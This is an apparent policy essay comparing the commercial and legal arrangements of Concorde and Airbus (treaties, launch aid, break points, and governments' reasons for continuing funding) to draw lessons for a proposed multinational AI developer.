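# Commercial Expectations in Airbus and Concorde, and What They Suggest for a Joint AI Project

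## The two programmes and what states wanted from them

Policy researchers have begun to propose a joint AI project, meaning a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) that several states fund or own. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) want middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the UK to form a "Public AI Company" that would put public value ahead of private profit. They also want its long-term success to depend on whether its models can compete with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. So even as its advocates describe it, a joint AI project would face some of the pressure on private firms to earn money and beat rivals.

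No group of states has yet built a frontier AI developer, so the evidence has to come from similar ventures. Two of the closest are Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and Airbus, the maker of ordinary jets. Like frontier AI, airliners require a large investment before the first sale, and only a few manufacturers can make them. Britain and France helped start both programmes in the same decade, against the same American competition. Only two airlines bought Concorde, while Airbus became the largest aircraft manufacturer in the world. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the arrangements behind the two programmes, because the products differed just as much and the governments that argued over Airbus were already paying for Concorde.

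### Concorde, 1962 to 2003

In March 1959 a British committee of officials and manufacturers recommended that the country build a supersonic airliner. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) relates from the cabinet papers that the government first looked for an American partner but did not find one. It then turned to France, and the two governments signed a treaty on 29 November 1962. The treaty, which the UK Government published as *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), committed them to share the work, the expenditure and the proceeds of sales equally. On the day it was signed, Julian Amery, the British aviation minister, told the House of Commons to expect a first flight in 1966 and an aircraft ready for the airlines by 1970. FlightGlobal's *Supersonic Decision* reproduces his statement.

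The first Concorde prototype flew in March 1969. By then 16 airlines held 74 options, which reserved delivery positions without binding the airlines to buy. Pan American gave up its options in January 1973, and the rest of the airline market then collapsed. In July 1974 Prime Minister Harold Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing agreed to finish the 16 production aircraft already in hand and build no more. Scheduled flights began in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. British Airways and Air France eventually had seven aircraft each, and Owen describes all 14 as in effect gifts. An Air France Concorde crashed outside Paris in July 2000, and both airlines retired the type in 2003.

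### Airbus, 1967 to 2001

In the mid-1960s several British and French firms were each planning a large short-haul airliner. If the firms built them all, none would sell enough to cover its costs, and American manufacturers already held more than 80 per cent of the world market, according to Airbus' *Our History*. In September 1967 ministers from France, Britain and West Germany signed a memorandum to begin developing a single aircraft, the A300. They also fixed each country's work share (its part of the work, and so of the jobs) at 37.5 per cent each for France and Britain and 25 per cent for Germany.

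Britain pulled out in 1969. West Germany offered to pay up to half the cost if France did the same, and in May 1969 the two countries launched a smaller version of the aircraft. Airbus Industrie was formed on 18 December 1970 as a groupement d'intérêt économique (GIE), a French legal form for a partnership of firms that stay separate. France's Aerospatiale and Germany's Deutsche Airbus each held half. CASA of Spain joined in 1971, and British Aerospace took 20 per cent in January 1979.

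The A300 entered service in May 1974, but from December 1975 Airbus closed virtually no deals for 18 months, and output fell to half an aircraft a month. Orders then recovered, and in 1984 Airbus launched the A320, a smaller single-aisle jet and the first of its best-selling family. It launched the very large A380 in December 2000. Aerospatiale, the German firm DASA and CASA merged to form EADS, which took 80 per cent of a new Airbus company, and Britain's BAE Systems held the other 20 per cent. This single company replaced the GIE in 2001, though Airbus dates the start of the new company's operations to July 2000.

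### Why an airliner is hard to finance

A manufacturer spends heavily for years before any airline takes delivery. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, estimated in a 1980s report that a new jet required an investment of $4 billion to $6 billion, excluding engines. Even a successful aircraft needed 10 to 15 years or more to earn that back. A programme lasted about 40 years in full: 7 to 10 of research and design, 15 to 20 of production, and another 15 in which airlines kept flying the last aircraft built.

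Each generation of airliners has cost at least twice as much to develop as the one before, even after adjusting for inflation, according to Transport Geography's *Aircraft Development Costs*. Cost forecasts are also poor. Boeing expected the 787 to take five years and cost $5.5 billion, but it took nine years and cost four times as much, according to Leeham News' *The Challenges of Airliner Development*. The earlier 777 was on schedule but cost twice the estimate. Boeing was a very experienced manufacturer, so one would not expect a new consortium of national firms to do better.

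Production brings a second period of losses because the first aircraft off a line cost far more to build than later ones. Under the learning curve, each time total output doubles, the cost of the next aircraft drops by a roughly constant proportion, commonly about a fifth. At that rate, if the first aircraft costs c, the nth costs about c × n^(−0.32). A programme breaks even once its total revenue from aircraft sales, minus the total cost of building the aircraft, equals the cost of development.

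Suppose, using round figures for illustration only, that development costs $5 billion, the first aircraft costs $200 million to build, and every aircraft sells for $60 million. The manufacturer loses money on each of the first 42 aircraft, by which point it has lost about $6 billion in total, including development. It breaks even at roughly the 330th aircraft. If it sells half that number, it recovers only about an eighth of the development money, because nearly all the profit comes from the later aircraft. Interest would raise the break-even number.

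Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar competed directly with the A300. For nearly all of the aircraft's 14-year production run, Lockheed sold it for less than the cost of building one more, and lost about $2.5 billion as a result, not counting development costs.

Aircraft makers also have few customers to spread the risk over. By the end of the 1970s Airbus had delivered 81 A300s to 14 airlines, and it launched the A320 with orders from five. There are even fewer sellers. In the 1990s the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Airbus made 90 per cent of deliveries outside the former Soviet Union. With so few sellers, one usually wins an order at another's expense.

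Private investors had reason to be wary. The National Academies cite one author close to the industry who named only the Boeing 707 and 727 as successes among 22 commercial jets, though they add that the evidence on profitability is not entirely consistent. The British government at first expected Concorde's manufacturers to pay for production themselves, but by 1966 it had admitted that they would not.

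### What the partner states asked for

A partner state here is any government that funds or part-owns a joint programme. Partner states can put commercial pressure on a programme by asking it to repay them, sell in volume, or win market share from a rival. In aviation these goals tend to go together, because repayment depends on long production runs, but they can also conflict. A manufacturer that cuts its prices to gain market share delays repayment. In a growing market, a manufacturer can sell more aircraft every year and still lose market share.

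Repayment was the vaguest of the three for Concorde. The treaty entitled each government to half the proceeds of sales but set no date or rate of return. The British terms for rejoining Airbus in 1979 were closer to ordinary lending. The government lent a reported £50 million towards developing the A310, a shorter version of the A300. This was launch aid, in which a government helps fund an aircraft's development and the manufacturer repays it mainly out of sales. Airbus as a whole did not make an operating profit until 1990, twenty years after the GIE began.

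Ministers had sales forecasts from the start. A cabinet memorandum of November 1962 estimated the world market for supersonic airliners at more than 400 by 1975, of which the Anglo-French aircraft might take "substantially less than 170". Later that month Amery told the cabinet that sales would be at least 150 to 170. An upper limit seems to have become a minimum within three weeks, while the cabinet was making its decision. Owen reports both figures without explaining the change.

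Amery also spoke in the Commons of "securing a substantial part of the world market for supersonic airliners". Airbus had a firmer target. By the company's own account, two of its founding managers, the engineer Roger Béteille and the production director Felix Kracht, set out to win at least 30 per cent of the market, and the aim later rose to 50 per cent. The ministers who met in July 1967 had declared a more general purpose, to strengthen European co-operation and promote economic and technological progress. If the company's account is right, pressure to beat a rival can develop inside a state-backed venture without any government demanding it.

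The other demands had little to do with sales. Jobs came up whenever money was short. In the late 1960s the French government threatened to stop financing Airbus because it could not go on paying for three aircraft at once. Henri Ziegler, the programme's general manager, replied that cancellation would put 30,000 people out of work, most of them French. Airbus says the threat then "evaporated". This is a company's flattering story about one of its founders, and it may leave out other reasons the government backed down, but Ziegler's choice of argument suggests that jobs mattered to the government. Concorde's equal work share also served to provide jobs, at some expense, since Britain and France each had a final assembly line and together built only 16 of the aircraft.

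Prestige mattered more for Concorde. R. A. Butler, the minister who chaired the cabinet committee on the project, listed the chance to raise British and French standing among its benefits and told the cabinet that the aircraft could not be justified on normal economic grounds. Two years later a new Labour government, looking for savings, promised to cut "prestige projects" and said it would urgently re-examine Concorde.

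Airbus's founders mainly wanted independence from American suppliers. They feared that European firms would end up as subcontractors to American ones, and that European airlines would have only American aircraft to buy. They did not insist on independence for every part, though. After Rolls-Royce dropped the engine it had promised, Airbus chose an American engine from General Electric for the first A300, on condition that the French firm Snecma helped to make it.

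Governments sometimes had conflicting aims. In 1962 Sir Henry Hardman, a senior official at the Ministry of Aviation, warned his minister that two of the ministry's policies might collide. The ministry was trying to build up the aircraft industry, but it was also requiring the state-owned airline BOAC to act commercially, which gave BOAC good reason to avoid an aircraft that would lose it money. The British loan for the A310 created a similar tension, because one condition was that a British airline order Airbus aircraft. Freddie Laker's private airline met that condition in 1978 by ordering ten A300s.

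### Funders, treaty partners and shareholders

Neither Airbus nor Concorde began as a company with governments for shareholders. *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure*, a Social Europe article by one of Tan's co-authors, offers Airbus as a blueprint and describes it as having been founded as a company.

Two governments undertook Concorde under a treaty that had no terms for leaving. A standing committee of their officials supervised the work, and four manufacturers built the airframe and engines under agreements the governments had approved. There was no Concorde company in which anyone could buy or sell a stake.

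From 1970 Airbus was owned by firms, some of which belonged to states. Aerospatiale was publicly owned in France until its privatisation in 1998, while Deutsche Airbus was a grouping of four German manufacturers. Governments mostly acted as lenders. In 1979 the British government lent the money and British Aerospace held the 20 per cent stake. In 1969 the West German government had lent money to Hawker Siddeley, the British wing-maker that remained a subcontractor after the British government left the programme. The members of the GIE were also its suppliers, and none of them had to disclose what it earned from Airbus work. Governments became direct shareholders only later, in the merged group.

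Tan and colleagues describe Airbus as marketing aircraft made by subsidiaries in each country. That fits the merged company, but under the GIE the national manufacturers owned the marketing organisation.

A government's rights and obligations in a programme depend on whether it is a shareholder, a provider of launch aid or a treaty partner. A shareholder can vote on the management, take a share of the profits and sell its stake. A government that has given launch aid has a claim on sales, and so a direct interest in how many aircraft the firm delivers. A treaty partner has obligations to another state that may continue after the commercial case has failed. A joint AI project with governments as its shareholders would look more like the Airbus of the 2000s than like either programme in the years when states took the largest risks.

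### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help to show how these demands worked in practice. Treaties and launch aid contracts set out what governments were entitled to, and public accounts record what they paid and got back, though there are gaps because the GIE's members were secretive. Cabinet papers are the best guide to why ministers kept paying, but officials and ministers wrote many of them to win an argument. Economists have modelled what the market would have looked like without Airbus, and their estimates depend on their assumptions. The long trade dispute between the United States and the European Union brought out financial details that would otherwise have stayed private, in filings that each side prepared to win the case. Company records are a useful source on market share but a weak one on failure. Experiments on sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be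 recovered, can isolate one possible reason for continuing a project like Concorde, but their participants are not ministers bound by a treaty. Other joint aerospace ventures help to show which features are common to state partnerships and which were peculiar to these two programmes.

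## Founding agreements and launch aid contracts

### The Concorde treaty

The treaty that committed Britain and France to Concorde has only seven articles, and in the text that the UK Government published, nearly all the financial terms are in the first. The two countries agreed to split work, spending and sales proceeds equally across development and production, including spare parts. The split applied to the aircraft as a whole, not to each component. They measured each country's share by the cost of the work done there, so a firm that spent more on the same work would count as having done more of the project. This can't have encouraged firms to economise.

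Julian Amery told the House of Commons that British firms would develop about two-thirds of the engine but only about 40 per cent of the airframe (Hansard, 1962). The treaty also obliged both sides to give equal attention to a medium-range version, which the French wanted, and a long-range version, which the British wanted for the Atlantic. By 1966, according to Owen, the partners had dropped the medium-range version. The treaty had no article allowing either partner to withdraw alone, although the two could agree to set aside its terms.

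The treaty had no cost ceiling, sales target, deadline or break point (a date or test at which a partner may leave). In 1974 an MP asked which of its provisions dealt with one country continuing alone, and a minister replied that there were none (Hansard, 1974). A year earlier, the Commons' Public Accounts Committee had named the lack of break points and the original decision to launch such a speculative project as the two main constraints on officials trying to contain the cost.

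The commitment grew quickly while officials were drafting it. One participant told Owen privately that the July 1962 draft covered only further feasibility studies, which the Treasury had capped at £50,000. By early November it had become an agreement to design an aircraft, and by 29 November an agreement to design and produce one. That day, Amery put the British share of the cost at £75 million to £85 million.

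This is one person's recollection, and the change may have been less sudden than it sounds. Hansard (1962) shows that in April 1962 the two countries' ministers had already agreed on principles for developing and producing an aircraft on a fifty-fifty basis, although they asked the firms only for a design study. Still, the July draft would have let ministers see the results of the studies before committing to anything more, and the final treaty removed that option.

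Britain also bound itself to France before it had settled terms with its own manufacturers. When the cabinet approved the project on 20 November, the Chancellor of the Exchequer complained that the firms would contribute only about £2 million for buildings and plant and £14 million towards the high cost of the first aircraft. He wanted the Exchequer to receive something from sales if the companies made a profit. The cabinet asked ministers to keep discussing the point, and Amery told the Commons nine days later that the negotiation was still under way.

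The government did not expect to recover all its money. A cabinet paper, which Owen reprints, proposed to recover "at least part" of it through a share of the proceeds. Recovering more would also have made the aircraft harder to sell. In the same paper, officials estimated that each aircraft would cost £3 million to produce, plus nearly £1 million if the partners spread the development cost over 170 aircraft. They thought the aircraft might cost rather less per seat to fly than Britain's VC10 and, on most routes, rather more than the Boeing 707, its main American competitor. Both comparisons assumed that the governments would write off the development cost. Recovering it in full would have raised the price by about a third.

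### BOAC's separate terms

The state-owned airline BOAC got a better arrangement than the government did. It told the cabinet committee that on purely commercial grounds it would rather have made no commitment. It also said that after its recent heavy losses it could not afford to take part unless the government underwrote the risk. The government agreed to underwrite it in a memorandum of understanding separate from the treaty.

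Under the plan the cabinet considered, BOAC would act as if it had already decided to buy Concorde and order four to six aircraft in 1964. Around the end of 1966, it would make a firm commercial decision. If it rejected the aircraft, the government would take over its commitments, which might come to £10 million; otherwise, BOAC would become fully responsible for paying for the order. The final memorandum, as Owen describes it, protected the airline until early flight trials had shown whether the aircraft suited it.

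BOAC's early commitment was partly meant to encourage other airlines to take a serious interest, but they could have learned little about the aircraft's prospects from an order that BOAC could abandon at no cost. BOAC did eventually order five Concordes in July 1972, after almost ten years with the kind of break point that the treaty gave neither government.

### The 75-order condition

The first Airbus agreement was much more cautious. IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), a history by the man who ran Airbus Industrie's finances from 1974 to 1986, dates the memorandum to 26 September 1967 and describes it as covering a preliminary phase in which the partners would define the aircraft. The British minister John Stonehouse told the Commons that this phase would last until mid-1968 and that continuing beyond it would depend on several conditions, in particular a commitment by the three national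 airlines to buy the aircraft (Hansard, *European airbus*).

In December 1967, an MP asked Stonehouse whether he stood by his earlier statement that the aircraft needed 75 orders before it could go ahead (Hansard, 1967). In February 1968, another MP asked whether the governments would cancel the project if the airlines had not committed themselves by that summer or if their orders fell short of 75 (Hansard, 1968).

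This was an imperfect test of demand. The three airlines were Air France, Lufthansa and British European Airways (BEA), and their governments were paying for the aircraft. A government that wanted the project to continue could pressure its own airline. When an MP asked in March 1968 about Lufthansa's intentions, Stonehouse answered that he had assurances from the German government, and he did not cite any promise from the airline (Hansard, 1968).

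The airlines disagreed about the size of aircraft they wanted. Eleven European airlines met in London in October 1965 and announced a common need for an aircraft with 200 to 300 seats. But according to IRSEM, Lufthansa wanted a smaller aircraft than BEA did, and Air France wanted a larger one. A joint order for 75 aircraft would have required at least two of these three airlines to accept a size they did not want.

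The orders never came. The first order Airbus records is a letter of intent from Air France for six aircraft, in September 1970. By then the original design had been dropped and Britain had left the project. *Perfidious Albion?* describes how Britain's withdrawal in 1969 soured relations with France, but the memorandum had committed Britain only to the first phase.

France and West Germany went ahead anyway, signing a new agreement for the smaller A300B on 29 May 1969, more than a year before any airline had ordered it. The condition gave a reluctant partner a way to leave, but it did not stop the other two governments from paying for an aircraft with no customers. They could waive the condition themselves, and they had strong reasons to do so.

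Thirty years later Airbus applied a similar test itself. Before launching the A380, it needed orders for about 30 aircraft from around five leading airlines, according to Aviation Strategy's *Airbus prepares to bet the company*. Those airlines had no obligation to support the project, and Airbus stood to lose a lot of its own money if it misjudged the market.

### The 1969 agreement and the GIE

The Franco-German agreement of 1969 was the first of a series. According to the *Executive Summary of the First Submission of the United States of America* (2006), from the Office of the US Trade Representative's (USTR) case against Airbus at the World Trade Organization, at least four more agreements covered the A300, the A310 and versions of them. Another agreement covered the A320, another covered the A330 and A340, and the governments made a joint decision on the A380. In 1969 the governments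 also set up an intergovernmental committee, an executive committee and an executive agency, which were still operating in 2006.

This arrangement let ministers decide separately on each new aircraft, whereas the Concorde treaty had committed them once for the whole programme. USTR claims that ministers agreed every time Airbus asked. American lawyers were trying to prove that launch aid was a single continuous programme, so they had good reason to play down any hesitation. Even if ministers did always agree, each agreement exposed the governments to losses on only one aircraft.

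The firms worked together through a GIE, a legal form introduced in France in 1967. Its members were jointly liable for its debts, without limit. If Airbus Industrie could not pay a supplier or compensate an airline, the creditor could pursue either Aerospatiale or Deutsche Airbus for the whole amount. A GIE needed no capital of its own, passed its profits and losses on to its members, and did not have to publish accounts.

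Unlimited liability probably reassured airlines, which were buying from a manufacturer that had never delivered an aircraft. It also exposed the French state to more risk than its launch aid alone. The state owned Aerospatiale and would have found it hard to let the firm collapse over Airbus's debts.

Without accounts, outsiders could not easily tell whether an aircraft was making money. Each member was a supplier and could take its profit in the price it charged for its part of the aircraft. A government that had asked for a share of Airbus's profits would have had to argue about those prices. Launch aid instead tied repayment to deliveries, which were much easier to count.

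### How launch aid works

Under launch aid, a government agrees to advance part of the cost of developing a particular aircraft, usually in instalments as the work proceeds. The money goes to the national manufacturer for its share of the work, so in Britain it went to British Aerospace, not Airbus Industrie.

The manufacturer repays launch aid through a levy on each aircraft delivered. Repayment doesn't begin until deliveries start, normally at least five years after the government has paid out the money, and USTR expected the gap to be closer to ten years for the A380. Levies are often small on the first aircraft and rise later, and some contracts exempt the first batch altogether. This helps the manufacturer when each aircraft costs the most to build, but it also means that a programme that ends early repays very little.

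Most contracts set the levy high enough to cover interest as well, if the aircraft sells as planned. Britain normally asked for 6 to 8 percentage points above inflation, according to Aviation Strategy's *What is launch aid?* (1999). British Aerospace thought this was expensive and was asking for a lower rate on the aircraft that became the A380. The USTR submission describes some launch aid as interest-free and the rest as cheaper than any commercial lender would have offered on the same terms.

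Some contracts also require the manufacturer to pay a royalty after it has repaid the advance with interest. In a later contract for an Airbus helicopter, the X6, for example, France agreed to advance €330 million, and Airbus agreed to make a payment on each helicopter, with the amount rising over time. Once Airbus had repaid the advance and the interest, it would owe France a royalty on its revenue from helicopters and spare parts, according to Lexxion, a publisher on European state aid law.

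If the aircraft does not sell, the government bears the loss on its loan. The loan is unsecured, so the government can't seize a factory or demand payment from the firm's other business. The manufacturer still loses whatever it has spent of its own money.

A simple example shows how much depends on sales. The figures are for illustration only and don't come from any contract. A government advances 100 at the start, and the manufacturer pays a levy of 0.4 on each aircraft. It delivers 40 aircraft a year from year 6 to year 20. The government receives 16 a year for 15 years, which comes to 240. Its annual return is the rate r that makes those payments worth 100 at the start:

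100 = Σ (0.4 × aircraft delivered in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t, for t = 6 to 20

Here r is about 7.35 per cent. The table compares this with two weaker sales records.

| Aircraft a year | Total aircraft | Total levy | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 600 | 240 | Return of about 7.35% a year |
| 20 | 300 | 120 | Return of about 1.4% a year |
| 12 | 180 | 72 | Loss of 28 |

The government recovers its 100, without interest, on the 250th aircraft. If the manufacturer sells all 600 but starts delivering three years late, the government's return falls to about 5.8 per cent. A royalty on later sales adds little to the return because it arrives so late. If the manufacturer sells another 200 aircraft in years 21 to 25 and pays a royalty of 0.1 on each, the government receives 20 more, but its return rises only from 7.35 to about 7.7 per cent.

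The example also helps to explain how British officials could think they were charging a high rate while American officials thought it was too low. If the three sales records in the table were equally likely, the average payment would be 9.6 a year and the government could expect a return of about 2.9 per cent. Anyone who assumed that sales would go to plan would still see the contract as a loan at more than 7 per cent. Whether the gap amounted to a subsidy was a central issue in the later trade dispute.

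### The British terms for the A320

Britain's contract for the A320 combined ordinary lending with launch aid. The government promised British Aerospace £250 million for design and development, of which it had paid £105.1 million by January 1986. It would pay nothing towards production. British Aerospace was to repay £50 million on a fixed schedule between 1990 and 1992 and the other £200 million through a levy on sales. The minister, Geoffrey Pattie, told the Commons that the terms should give the government a positive return after inflation (Hansard, 1986).

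The fixed part reduced the government's risk, because British Aerospace would still have owed a fifth of the money if the A320 had failed completely. USTR describes all launch aid to Airbus as repayable through a levy on deliveries, which is too broad for this contract. Repayment of most of the British money did depend on sales, but in his answer Pattie gave neither the levy on each aircraft nor the number of sales at which the government would break even.

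The terms were still much tighter than those for Concorde. In 1962 the government had agreed to pay nearly all of Britain's share of the development costs before it knew how much the manufacturers would pay back. For the A320 it fixed the sum in advance, took no part in production and had a schedule for at least some of the repayment.

### What a levy encourages

A levy gives the government a direct interest in the number of aircraft sold. In the example, the government has already spent its 100 and earns 0.4 from each extra aircraft sold. Its demand for repayment therefore becomes a demand for volume, which gives it a reason to help with exports, encourage its national airline to buy and support production through a bad year.

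But the government does not need those sales to be profitable, because it receives the same levy whether the manufacturer sells an aircraft at a loss or at a good profit. A royalty on revenue, like the one in the X6 contract, would at least fall when the price fell.

A levy on each sale may make a manufacturer somewhat less willing to win market share with discounts, even though its government would gain from every extra order. Take the airliner from the earlier example, which cost $5 billion to develop and sold for $60 million. If a government had advanced a third of the development cost on the terms above, the levy would be nearly $7 million per aircraft. A manufacturer that had to cut its price to beat a rival would have to pay the levy out of that reduced price.

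If sales collapse, a private lender would press hardest for repayment, but under launch aid the manufacturer owes little or nothing on the advance while it designs something better. This is the main attraction of launch aid for a firm entering a market with a high risk of failure. It also lets a firm survive without earning enough to repay its funders, and managers may take on aircraft they would have rejected if they had to repay the money regardless.

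A firm's incentive to make an aircraft profitable depends on how much of its own money is at stake. USTR puts the governments' share of Airbus's development financing at between 33 and 100 per cent, depending on the aircraft. At 33 per cent, the firm has paid for two-thirds of the development and still has a strong reason to care whether the aircraft earns money, but at 100 per cent it has much less to lose.

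Similarly, if states funded an AI developer in return for a levy on each subscription, they would want as many subscribers as possible and would not lose anything directly if the developer sold subscriptions below cost.

### The 1992 agreement with the United States

In 1992 the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, agreed to limit government support for large airliners. Launch aid could cover at most 33 per cent of the cost of a new aircraft project, according to Aviation Strategy. The agreement tied the interest to the government bond rate, plus one percentage point on part of the aid.

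The cap probably mattered more than the interest rate. If the aircraft in the example cost 300 to develop, governments could now advance 99, and the firm would have to fund the remaining 201 itself or borrow it commercially. At sales of 12 aircraft a year, the governments would lose about 28 and the firm could lose several times as much. So the agreement restored much of the pressure on the firm to earn money, although it left the levy in place.

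The interest rule was weaker than it looks because repayment still depended on sales. A government that lent at its own borrowing cost plus one percentage point would just about cover its costs on an aircraft that sold well, with very little left over to offset losses on aircraft that failed.

### Why the Concorde treaty had no break point

Agreements and contracts record what each party had to do, but rarely why they accepted the terms. The Concorde treaty, for example, had no break point. Officials searched the files for the origin of this omission and found nothing in the cabinet minutes. At a 1998 seminar, edited by Owen, several of the people involved gave different explanations.

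Peter Thorneycroft, the aviation minister, did most of the negotiating before Amery took over in July 1962. Christopher Benjamin, who had worked for Thorneycroft, once asked him about the missing clause. Thorneycroft replied that for an Anglo-French project this large "you cannot start out on the assumption that you are going to stop". Benjamin took this to mean that Thorneycroft wanted a lasting symbol of Britain's place in Europe.

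Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard a less idealistic explanation from colleagues. They had pointed out that it was unusual for a treaty between two countries to have no termination clause, and were told that it had been left out deliberately because the French would usually back out. Sir Philip Jones, who later ran the project for the British government, recalled that a European rocket programme of the same period also had no break clause, to stop Britain's partners from leaving.

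Peter Jay, a journalist and former Treasury official, had heard that Amery boasted in private of writing an agreement that no later government could afford to leave. Benjamin doubted this. He thought Amery was vain and had come to exaggerate his part in a treaty that was mostly Thorneycroft's work.

These recollections date from 36 years later, and some are second-hand. They are partly compatible, since a minister could want a symbol of European co-operation and still distrust the French. If Denza's colleagues were right, Britain left out the break point to hold France to the project, but Britain was the partner that later wanted to leave.

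Some of the later terms were also confidential. In 1968 the British minister Tony Benn and his French counterpart, Jean Chamant, agreed on what would count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which might allow the two countries to stop the project. In July 1974 an MP asked the government to publish the obligations from those discussions. The government referred him to the 1962 treaty and said the 1968 letters were confidential (Hansard, 1974).

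## Why governments kept paying

When the two ministers exchanged those letters in 1968, British governments had doubted Concorde for four years. People who worked on the project have given several reasons why Britain never left: the damages it might owe France, national honour, jobs in Bristol, the hope of joining the European Economic Community, and the race against a planned American supersonic airliner. Some of these reasons mattered only in certain years, so this section takes the decisions in order.

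### The 1962 decision

The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, tried to stop the project 17 months before the treaty. In June 1961 the Chancellor, Selwyn Lloyd, proposed announcing that Britain would abandon the supersonic airliner, but his statement to Parliament in July did not mention it. Owen also records that another Treasury minister, Henry Brooke, told the cabinet committee in 1962 that he did not think the aircraft was commercially viable.

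That November the committee's chairman, Butler, told the cabinet that most members agreed with Brooke. The committee also looked at jobs. Britain's aircraft industry employed 293,000 people, and its two largest airframe groups had 8,750 design staff at the end of 1961. Concorde would need about 600 designers by the end of 1963. Officials concluded that the industry could do without the aircraft, at least in the short term, so jobs probably did not decide the matter.

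Butler was more worried that Britain would be left behind. If it stayed out while America, and perhaps Russia and France, went ahead, it might be giving up on large airliners altogether. Sir Philip Jones thought the hope of catching up was critical. Engineers in both countries wanted to overtake the Americans by going straight to supersonic flight, and they assumed passengers would always pay for speed.

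Sir Peter Baldwin, who worked in the cabinet secretariat at the time, remembered a more personal reason. He told the 1998 seminar that the cabinet's discussion was desultory until the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, said, "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone." Baldwin called this a decision taken on national honour. The minutes of 20 November, when the cabinet approved the project, don't include the remark, though cabinet minutes usually summarise discussions rather than quote them. John McEnery, another former official, wondered whether Macmillan had realised that France had no engine that could power the aircraft. If McEnery was right about the engine, de Gaulle would have found it very hard to build Concorde alone.

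*The Road to Concorde* (2002) argues that Britain's 1961 application to join the Common Market and America's refusal to be a partner weakened Britain's position and pushed it towards France. *A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) concludes that political and technological motives outweighed economic ones in both countries.

When Aubrey Jones, as Minister of Supply, first suggested a joint aircraft to the French in June 1959, he did so partly to protect it from the Treasury. He was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft projects to save money and thought a joint one would be harder to cancel.

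The annual cost also looked small. Officials expected Britain to spend about £12 million a year at the peak. M. J. Michell, who worked on Concorde at the trade department from 1969 to 1973, thought the yearly sums were never large enough to force Britain out. He also thought people always felt that all would be well once they got past the next difficulty.

### The failed cancellation of 1964–65

The Conservative government that had signed the treaty was the first to reconsider it. In June 1964, with costs rising, the cabinet decided that withdrawing was not politically feasible for the moment and agreed to review the question later in the year, but it lost an election before it could do so.

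The new Labour government inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cancel Concorde. Roy Jenkins, its aviation minister, told the seminar that three senior ministers had in effect made the decision within days, with one of them dissenting. They did not consult Jenkins, who was outside the cabinet and learned of it on his third day in the job. He had doubts about the aircraft, but he thought it foolish to present a treaty partner with a decision before discussing it. The cabinet overruled him. George Brown, one of the three ministers, insisted on the sentence in the published statement about urgently re-examining Concorde. Jenkins insisted on presenting the government's position as an inclination to cancel, not a final decision.

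The French government objected strongly. Jenkins's most senior official, Sir Richard Way, wrote to him in November that if the aim had been to abandon Concorde with the greatest possible breach with France, the government had "succeeded admirably". That month Jenkins gave his colleagues five options:

- break the treaty
- persuade France to accept a £3 million research programme instead
- stop after two prototypes
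- bring in Germany and Italy
- approach the United States about a three-way project

Ministers chose none of them.

The law officers, the British government's senior legal advisers, expected France to win if it sued Britain at the International Court in The Hague. Jenkins remembered them putting the damages at about £200 million. Denza, who had researched the question for the Foreign Office, said the precedents would have required Britain to compensate France for its losses. The figure rose with the cost of the aircraft, so no estimate could be final.

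Jenkins may have been remembering a later estimate. In the cabinet papers that Owen reprints, the £200 million figure first appears in January 1968. France's losses would have been roughly the unspent part of Britain's share. In June 1966 that was £145 million for the work needed to certify the aircraft as airworthy, and it was presumably lower in 1964, before some of the cost increases. Still, a claim much smaller than £200 million could have cancelled out most of the savings from leaving.

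Jenkins had other reasons for changing course. He feared that if the government paid damages for cancelling Concorde and got nothing in return, its opponents would bring them up whenever it refused to spend money on something else. The government was also about to cancel two military aircraft and was considering cancelling a third, the TSR-2 bomber. He thought losing all of these and Concorde within six months would be too much for the industry. So jobs and factories probably mattered more than they had in 1962.

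The Common Market probably mattered less. Jenkins was the most pro-European member of the government, and he did not think Europe had influenced the cabinet much. In January 1965 he told the Commons that ministers still had doubts about Concorde's finances but would stand by the treaty.

### Would France have sued?

Jenkins later believed that Britain had given in too soon. France had sent three formal notes of protest, and he heard from very senior people that the third was its last attempt. On this account, if Britain had held firm, France would have grudgingly accepted cancellation without going to court. He admitted he could not fully verify this. He also thought Britain could almost certainly have arranged "a quiet funeral" if it had approached France confidentially at the beginning.

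Handel Davies, a senior aviation official who had gone to Paris with Jenkins, disagreed. He knew his French counterparts well and had no doubt that they intended to take Britain to court, though he said he was speaking only of officials, not ministers. Jenkins replied that the finance minister in particular was an exception. This was Giscard d'Estaing, who would be president by the summer of 1974.

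Michell learned from conversations many years later that the French ministry's own lawyers had expected to lose. He also pointed out that France left another joint project, the AFVG military aircraft, without penalty. But France left in 1967, too late to reassure ministers in 1965.

All three men could be right. French officials may have meant to sue even though their lawyers were pessimistic and some of their ministers were reluctant. No one in London knew this when the cabinet had to decide, and the evidence for it is still mostly British. The French speakers at the seminar had worked on the aircraft's design, testing or early feasibility studies, and none had been a minister or a government lawyer. Without the French legal advice and the ministers' papers, it is hard to say how much of the threat was bluff.

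### Looking for a lawful way out, 1966 to 1969

By June 1966 Britain's share of the cost up to certification had more than doubled to £185 million, of which it had spent about £40 million. Sir Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, expected the total to reach £250 million, of which Britain might recover £30 million to £35 million from sales. He told Harold Wilson, the Prime Minister, that the economic case for withdrawing was stronger than ever, but that withdrawing could cost nearly as much as staying in.

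Trend also suspected that the French would be glad to stop if they could put all the blame on Britain. He suggested that Wilson sound out the French Prime Minister, Georges Pompidou, without giving the impression that Britain was thinking of leaving again. If Trend was right, both governments may have preferred to end the project, but whichever proposed this first risked being blamed and perhaps sued. Each therefore had a reason to look more committed than it was. Partner states in any joint project could get stuck in the same way if a state is penalised for withdrawing by itself but not for withdrawing by agreement.

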